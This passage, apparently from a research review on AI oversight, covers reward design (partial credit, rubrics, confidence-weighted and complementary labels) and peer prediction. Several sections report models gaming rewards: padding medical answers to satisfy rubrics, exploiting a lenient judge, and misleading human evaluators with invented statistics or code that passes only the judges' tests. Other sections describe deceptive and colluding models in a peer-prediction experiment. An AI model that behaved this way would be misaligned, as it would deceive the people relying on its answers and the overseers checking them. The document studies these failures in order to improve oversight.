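| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

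Partial credit sped up early learning in the first configuration, but the lead disappeared. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward did better every time.

Programs that scored higher were often no closer to being correct. One task was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of the numbers in all the other positions. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time on the rest. Another program, which was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error, scored lower. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no attempt had passed every test, and used a language model to sort the failed attempts into dead ends and those that a small fix would repair. On 57% of the problems, partial credit reinforced at least one dead end and penalised at least one fixable attempt.

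Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason why half-right answers can hold a model back. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes an answer's score up at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 30% of the time, which earns 0.5, and a right one 1% of the time, which earns 1. Everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.16. The push towards the half-right answer is 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102, and the push towards the right one is 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084, about a twelfth as strong. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. Giving half-right answers no credit would avoid this.

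Their theory assumes training uses the exact average over all possible answers. If training instead samples 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that none of this model's answers would be fully right, and an all-or-nothing reward would then teach it nothing. Partial credit is therefore most useful when right answers are too rare to appear in the sample, as long as the partial scores reflect progress.

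Two smaller comparisons showed little difference between graded and binary rewards. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% on question-answering tests when the reward measured word overlap with the right answer, and 48.0% when it required an exact match. In *R3S* (2026), a model scored 46.8% on a multilingual test after training with a three-level reward for translating mathematics problems, and 47.4% with a two-level one.

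Marks on individual steps of reasoning have worked better. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on people's marks for each step of mathematical solutions and another on whether the final answer was right. They used each to choose among many solutions written by a language model. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the other for 72%. The people who marked the steps could follow the mathematics, so this result is evidence only for step marks that are accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a newer method, LongTraceRL, that rewards intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so that a correct answer with sound reasoning gets a higher reward than one reached by luck.

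### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

For open-ended questions, researchers usually compare rubrics with a single overall score, not with a pass-or-fail verdict. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training with rubrics beat training on an overall score from 1 to 10 by 12 points. But letting the judge see a reference answer before giving its overall score, with no rubric, added 7.8 points, so about two thirds of the gain could come from knowing what a good answer looks like. In their best method, the judge read all the criteria and then gave one score, rather than adding up separate marks. Still, rubric training improved results by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a model can't gain by satisfying a rubric.

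*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the weighted sum of separate marks for medical answers raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the reply shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

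A weighted sum lets a model make up for missing an important point by collecting easy ones. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. They then kept the criteria but changed how they converted the marks into a reward.

| Reward | Detailed criteria | Physicians' criteria |
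|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate marks | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, with partial credit in each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One rewritten group, with credit only if everything holds | 33.5 | 36.9 |

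Every alternative to the plain sum helped, but all left the model far below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. Halving the maximum length of answers barely helped (27.1). The method in the last row is closest to the single verdict in the ten-part example. It had the expected drawback that all the attempts at a question earned the same reward in about two thirds of cases.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. In one set of runs, GPT-4o-mini marked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during the Qwen model's training. Its marks agreed with those of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, so it was about as accurate as the overseer in the ten-part example. But its errors were not random. In science, it wrongly gave credit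 more than four times as often as it wrongly withheld it. For example, it sometimes gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

The model exploited these errors during training. On the medical run, all three stronger models rejected 39% of its newly credited criteria at the first check and 65% by the end. With a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training with the more accurate judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. When the three strong models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and very little was on criteria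 that penalised errors or padding.

The accuracy of the marks therefore doesn't fully predict what a model will learn from them. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with different AI judges and measured each judge's agreement with stronger reference judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training with two judges that scored 0.83 and 0.76 produced equally good medical models, but training with another that scored about 0.76 produced a model worse than the untrained one. The weakest judge, at 0.54, improved an 8-billion-parameter model but harmed one with 1.7 billion. The reference judges evaluated the trained models with the same kind of rubric as the training judges used, so this study would have counted hollow gains, like those Mahmoud and colleagues found, as real ones.

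*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that models often exploit rewards because a complex goal has been reduced to one number, and recommends rubrics and step-level feedback as partial remedies. The medical experiments complicate that advice, since the separate marks were still combined into one number. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends checking for the problem during training by having a second, stronger judge mark the same answers and tracking how far the two judges' scores diverge.

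### Confidence as a signal

Overseers can also report how sure they are, which allows soft labels that give each answer a probability. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 50 human classifications for each of 10,000 small photographs. If 35 of 50 people see a cat in a blurred picture and 15 see a dog, the soft label is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Image classifiers trained on these labels performed better on unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on ordinary labels.

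When verdicts are near chance, knowing the overseer's confidence can provide more information than the verdicts alone. Suppose an overseer is 51% accurate on 95% of cases and 71% accurate on the other 5%, which averages 52%. If the learner can't tell which cases are which, each verdict carries about 0.0012 bits. If the overseer identifies them, the average rises to 0.0068 bits, nearly six times as much, and almost all of that information comes from the few confident verdicts. When a learner combines independent verdicts on the same question, the best weight for a verdict with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), so a 71% verdict should count about 22 times as much as a 51% one.

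Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, applied this idea to pairwise comparisons. They trained a small model, with 125 or 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human choices in a preference dataset. The small model then chose the better response in each remaining pair, and a larger model trained on those choices with the weight

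weight = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the probability that the small model gave to its own choice. A pair with p = 0.51 gets a weight of 0.02, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.8. The weight is twice the advantage over chance that the small model claims to have.

Afzali and colleagues evaluated the larger models by measuring how often a separate reward model scored the models' responses higher after preference training than before it. The average across three datasets, three training methods and two pairs of models was 69.1% with weighted labels, 65.8% with human labels on the same response pairs, and 65.7% with an earlier method that uses unweighted labels from a small model.

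The comparison with the earlier method also reflects better labels, because that method trains its small model differently. In a separate check, the earlier model's choices matched human ones only 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the new method. On one dataset the match was about 52%. Labels so close to chance oddly did as well as human ones, and a control with coin-toss labels would help explain why. A cleaner test kept the small model the same and changed only the weights. Models trained with the weight above averaged 72.7%, compared with 69.4% for a weight of p, which still gives half weight to pairs on which the small model is undecided. All these results come from single training runs.

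### Confident mistakes

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of success, so that 70% of judgements made with 70% confidence are right. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated, but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1. Checking calibration requires cases with known answers at each level of confidence, and hundreds or more at levels near chance.

Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. If an overseer who claims to be 90% sure is right 60% of the time, a developer who knows this can treat "90%" as 60%. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. An overseer who says "52%" every time and is right 52% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the stated confidence doesn't show which verdicts are more likely to be right.

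Weighting labels by confidence works worst when overseers are most confident where they are most often wrong. Suppose 95% of the labels have 52% confidence and are 52% accurate, while the other 5% have 90% confidence but are only 30% accurate. Overall, 50.9% of the labels are right. With the weights of Afzali and colleagues, each label in the first group gets a weight of 0.04 and each label in the second gets 0.8. Only 41% of the total weight then supports right answers, so the weighting makes a slightly helpful set of labels harmful.

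Soft labels based on disagreement have the same weakness. If 50 people make the same mistake about a picture, the soft label assigns high confidence to the wrong answer.

### Ruling out one option

An overseer who can't identify the right answer may still know that a particular option is wrong. A complementary label records that the option is wrong. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the illness is not a heart disease.

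An overseer who reliably rules out wrong options can still give verdicts that are close to chance. Suppose a question has 16 options and a specialist can exclude one wrong option, chosen at random, but knows nothing about the rest. The specialist can reject an AI system's answer only if the system picked the excluded option, which catches one wrong answer in 15. If the specialist accepts everything else, the verdicts are 53% accurate on a set where half the AI's answers are correct.

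Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from exclusions alone. Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy and q the share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because it is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options. Therefore

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

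and solving for A gives the estimator

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option 86.7% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.867 − 2 = 60%.

The estimate is right on average but noisier than one based on the same number of ordinary labels, which name the right answer. To match the precision of one ordinary label, a developer needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

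exclusions. For four options and 60% accuracy, that is 1 + 2/0.6, or about 4.3. For 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71. Exclusions are therefore most economical when there are few options and the system is already good.

The estimator works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be excluded. Yin and colleagues ensure this by picking an option at random and asking the specialist responsible for it whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives an exclusion. If specialists instead chose what to exclude, they might pick absurd options that the system never picks. Then q would be 1 and the estimate would be 100%, whatever the system's accuracy. If they always excluded the option that a 60% accurate system picks when it is wrong, q would be 0.6 and the estimate would be −20%.

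False exclusions also distort the accuracy estimate. If specialists exclude the right answer in 5% of their labels, the estimated accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60% to 53%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling noisy and biased exclusions but did not include them in their experiments.

They tested the estimator on five benchmark settings, mostly with the small model GPT-5 nano. When they used the cost formula to choose the number of exclusions, the average estimates differed by 2 to 4 percentage points from the accuracy measured with all the true answers. With only as many exclusions as ordinary labels, the estimates were far less stable. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, they averaged 77.0%, close to the reference of 78.0%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points.

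The hardest case was sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, where the system was right only about a fifth of the time. Ordinary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 19.4%, and exclusions gave 10.8%. Yin and colleagues used 15 exclusions per ordinary label, far fewer than the roughly 70 the formula requires. Combining the two kinds of label, with more weight on the less noisy estimate, usually gave steadier results than either kind alone. No specialists took part in any of these tests; the researchers generated the exclusions from the true answers, which guaranteed that they were correct and randomly chosen.

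Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to improve AI systems. Two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, try different ways of organising calls to a language model, without changing the model itself, and keep the arrangements that score best. With scores based on exclusions, both programs found arrangements that beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts.

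The researchers ran each search twice, once with q as the score and once with the estimated accuracy, and reported the better result, which favours their method. One score is an increasing linear function of the other, so both rank any set of arrangements identically on the same labels. Any difference between the runs must therefore come from chance or from how the search program responds to the size of the numbers. A search guided by random exclusions would also be a fairer comparison than the hand-designed arrangements, which involved no search.

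## Systematic errors that richer feedback does not remove

Richer feedback can still be wrong. Suppose a country taxes income up to $50,000 at 20% and only the income above that at 40%. An AI system correctly says that a pay rise from $50,000 to $52,000 increases take-home pay by $1,200. The overseer believes, as many people do, that crossing the threshold raises the rate on the whole income, and calculates that take-home pay would fall from $40,000 to $31,200.

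This overseer marks the correct answer wrong. In a comparison, they prefer an answer that advises turning down the rise, and if they have to exclude one option, they exclude the correct one. In a critique, they point to the exact line where the system taxed only the extra $2,000. In a correction, they put the loss at $8,800, and in a rationale, they explain the supposed rule.

Richer feedback can teach the student the overseer's misconceptions, which is the most serious objection to the hope that it can make up for weak oversight. A bare verdict leaves the student to guess what is wrong with the answer, whereas a critique and a correction spell out the misconception. A capable student was probably trained on plenty of text by people who make the same mistake, so it may need only a few examples to learn it.

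### Errors that do not average out

Independent random errors shrink as feedback accumulates, but a shared lean does not. If each estimate misses the truth by a fixed amount b plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.3 and σ = 1, this is 1.09 for one estimate, 0.10 for 100 and 0.0901 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.09. A richer format that reduces σ only makes the learner settle on the wrong value sooner.

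Voting can make these errors more frequent. If 60% of overseers hold the tax misconception, a randomly chosen overseer is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 randomly chosen overseers is wrong about 98% of the time.

There is little direct evidence that students learn human misconceptions in this way. Burns and colleagues showed that students recover much better from random label flips than from learnable errors, but those errors came from small models rather than people. There is better evidence that people's errors are systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency among annotators in two preference datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point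 scale. Removing people who only added random noise would have barely changed the mean ratings. The remaining annotators were not necessarily right, though, since the two groups may also differ in what they consider harmful.

Asking overseers for reasons may not expose systematic errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts, secretly swapped some of their choices, and found that they missed 91% of the swaps. Someone who accepts the opposite of their own choice could presumably also justify it, so a rationale written afterwards may reveal little about what drove the choice. Wu also trained reward models on corrupted labels. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed pairwise accuracy, the usual check.

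### Convincing wrong answers

Training can also push a model towards the errors its overseers miss. In the best-known human study of this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another small model to write Python programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

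Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to the story questions and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Human error rate before training | Human error rate after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
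| Questions, reward from chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people were right 41.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. On one programming problem, its program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, although it failed the judge's first test.

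The judges reported their confidence on a five-point scale, which Wen and colleagues converted to verdicts. Keeping the five-point ratings would not have corrected the error on the story questions, where more of the wrong answers received 100% confidence after training. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether finer-grained feedback is more robust, but did not do so.

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and described serious flaws. The reward models for the story questions were not given the story, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. The model in training was given a version cut to fewer than 500 tokens, when the average story has about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the cut version did not contain enough information to answer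 the question, so the model could not learn to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used chat preferences by giving both the reward model and the model in training the full story, switching to Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. They also tested their other changes with the original study's limits on information, so the reward model saw no story and the model in training saw a shortened one. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the misleading pattern did not return, so it must also have depended on other details of the original setup. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the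 study or repair the other two settings.

The flaws make the study much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. They do not invalidate the human measurements, in which people who could consult the story approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. A reward model without the story also resembles an overseer who cannot check the facts at all. The repaired run suggests that when feedback depends on whether answers are correct, a model can get more reward by being right.

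*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence between approval and honesty. After preference training, over 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, far more than before. On one of the paper's benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

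### Help that gave no overall advantage

The two confirmation-bias studies by Recchia and colleagues also tested ways of helping people judge a model's answers.

In the study with 192 participants, half read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model. The planned tests found no significant benefit from the arguments, but an exploratory analysis found that people who had read them were more accurate when the model was wrong. Oversight exists to catch those cases, so showing people arguments for both answers deserves a larger test. Across both groups, people moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the odds they assigned to its answer rose by a factor of about 2.2 when it was wrong and 4.5 when it was right.

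In the study with 106 freelancers, half received a list of AI-written questions to research. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Among the first 67 people, the list significantly lowered accuracy, from 74% to 72%. The questions may have been the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

Doing research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias and say people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A rationale based on such research could include accurate sources and still support the wrong answer.

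Another ten people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers. The group is too small to conclude much from, but it illustrates how an average can hide people whose feedback is far more useful than everyone else's.

### When a supervisor's accuracy is the wrong measure

How much a systematic error matters depends on whether the student can learn it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simplified student that predicts a number and can represent only some patterns in its input. The student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that lies in those patterns and filters out the rest. If risk means average squared error, then

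student's risk = A + inherited error

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels.

In the two-dimensional example, the student can represent one pattern but not the other, and A = 2. The supervisors' average squared error is 4 in one pattern and 1 in the other, for a total of 5.

| Where the larger error lies | Supervisors' average error | Error the student inherits | Student's risk |
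|---|---|---|---|
| In the pattern the student cannot represent | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| In the pattern the student can represent | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The supervisors are equally accurate in both cases, but training improves on them in one and makes things worse in the other.

The tax misconception is a short general rule, so a language model can represent it easily. A tired overseer's slips follow no pattern in the text, so a student is more likely to filter them out. Greater capability alone does not solve the problem. By the same formula, a student that could represent both patterns would have A = 0 but would inherit the full error of 5. The formula does not account for what a real model learned earlier, which may lead it to favour the truth even when it can represent the misconception.

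The theory covers squared error and linear learners, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. How often the two measures rank supervisors differently in practice is an open question.

### What unlabeled data cannot show

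Li and Cai show that without any true answers, a developer may be unable to tell which case applies, even with unlimited outputs and supervisors' labels. They construct two worlds that differ only in the true answers. The inputs, the two supervisors, their labels and the trained students are the same. The errors of one supervisor and its student in each world are as follows.

| | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
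|---|---|---|
| One world | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| The other world | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on this supervisor's labels does harm in one world and helps in the other. The reverse is true for the other supervisor. The developer can't observe any difference between the two worlds, so any procedure for deciding whether training helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Adding any quantity to the true answers and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. So disagreements show how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what the errors have in common. Ten supervisors who share the tax misconception will agree perfectly and so will look reliable.

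A few clean labels, taken from the true answers, can supply the missing information. In the two-world example, the developer only needs to know whether the truth rises or falls with one known pattern, and one clean label shows which. Weighting m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknowns, however large the student is. For five supervisors and labels with an average square of at most 1, Li and Cai's bound implies that 100 clean labels keep the expected avoidable error below 4/100.

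Overseers who misunderstand the task can't provide clean labels. A developer has to get them from problems with known solutions, from errors planted on purpose, or from waiting for outcomes. Random sampling can miss the cases that matter. If a misconception affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of including none of them. It is better to pick cases where overseers are likely to share a mistake.

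### Asking what other people will say

Overseers may also know something about one another's mistakes. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than the crowd predicted.

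Suppose 100 overseers must say whether a program is sound or flawed. Half of all programs are flawed. The overseers know from experience that 90% of them approve a sound program and 65% approve a flawed one. This program is flawed, and 65 of them approve it, so the majority is wrong.

An overseer who approves the program should put the chance of a flaw at 0.65/(0.65 + 0.90), or 42%, and predict that 79.5% of the group will approve. One who rejects it should put the chance at 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or 78%, and predict 70.6%. The average prediction is

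0.65 × 79.5% + 0.35 × 70.6% = 76.4%

Only 65% approve. Rejections reach 35% when the group predicted 23.6%, so the rule correctly selects "flawed".

The rule works here because every prediction is a mixture of the two possible rejection rates, 10% and 35%, so the average prediction must lie between them. Rejections therefore exceed the average prediction if the program is flawed and fall below it if the program is sound. With 100 overseers, the gap of about 11 points is 2.4 times the typical fluctuation in the vote, so the rule would usually succeed.

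The rule works only if some overseers see something that the others miss. If 10% of them reject a program whether or not it is flawed, rejection will be no more common than expected. The overseers must also have a realistic idea of one another's mistakes. Suppose the same overseers wrongly believe that only 20% of them would approve a flawed program. Those who approve this one will then predict 77% approval and those who reject it 28%, for an average of 60%. Actual approval is higher, at 65%, so the rule selects "sound" and repeats the majority's mistake. It can correct a misconception that some people recognise as common, but not one that everybody shares.

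### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related method to score answers from language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, doesn't judge the answers. It estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target, before and after reading another's, the source. The source earns

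log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

and its total is the sum over all targets and experts. If the source's answer raises the target's probability from 25% to 50%, the source earns log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.92.

The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will say. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often predict other people's mistakes, but someone who hasn't is less able to predict the right solution. A well-informed minority can therefore still score well.

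Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones, without using any ground-truth answers. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. With the smallest expert, a 0.135-billion-parameter model, this training restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on direct judgements by either that model or a 7-billion-parameter one. The experiment tested the recovery of an ability the model already had, and most of the participants were honest.

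Ordinary AI judges were worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times, and it tended to improve as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer damages its predictions more. They saw the same trend with the misleading question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

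The detailed results are more mixed. In tests with an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring 1.5-billion-parameter models, the opposite of a weak expert overseeing a strong model. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

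The theoretical guarantee is that no participant can expect to gain by lying when the others are honest. It requires a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove an approximate version for agents whose beliefs differ but come from the same population. This version needs large numbers of participants and experts, at least

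(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

of each. Here I limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, L limits how much agents' beliefs can differ, K is the number of possible answers, ε is the gain from lying that the guarantee tolerates and δ is the chance that it fails. With I = 2, L = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,300 participants and as many experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

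Collusion is another weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. Results were better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Peer prediction also rewards participants for reporting their beliefs honestly, even when those beliefs are wrong. Models that learned the tax misconception from the same text would predict one another's mistaken answers well and could earn high scores. The method is therefore better suited to a strong model that withholds the correct answer than to an error that every participant makes honestly.

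### What the feedback costs

Most of the available times are for verdicts. The time was three minutes for a story question in the study by Wen and colleagues. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues, it was about seven minutes for people who questioned a model and about 20 for those who researched online. The code reviews that McAleese and colleagues collected, which are closer to critiques, took about 50 minutes. The tasks are too different for these figures to show how much time each format takes, and none of these studies timed the same people giving verdicts, comparisons, critiques and rubric marks on the same outputs.

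Recchia and colleagues paid the first group of freelancers $840 for 48 researched answers and offered another $100 in total for a few sentences of reasoning on each. That is about $2 per rationale on top of $17.50 per answer, or 12% more. Recording the reasons may add little because much of an overseer's time presumably goes into reading and checking. A critique that forces someone to examine every step could cost much more.

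When errors are random, the value of a judgment grows with the square of its advantage over chance. A comparison that is 60% accurate has five times the advantage of a verdict that is 52% accurate, so it is worth about 25 verdicts. If a verdict takes three minutes, the comparison is the better use of time as long as it takes no more than 75 minutes.

Many cheap verdicts can replace better feedback in this case, but the total cost is high. At 52% accuracy, it takes about 625 verdicts to match one correct label. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement of a story answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one, which averages $2.28 at this accuracy. The 625 verdicts would cost about $1,425 and take 31 hours. An expert who could settle the question in a day would often be cheaper.

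Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction with two participants and one expert takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor for 37,000 questions, or about two to eight seconds per question. An ordinary AI judge takes 10 to 30 hours.

With a fixed error of 0.3 and random errors of standard deviation 1, systematic error makes up half of the squared error that remains after 11 verdicts. Beyond that point, most of the remaining error is systematic, so further verdicts from the same kind of overseer cannot remove it, and the developer would do better to spend the money on a few cases with known answers.
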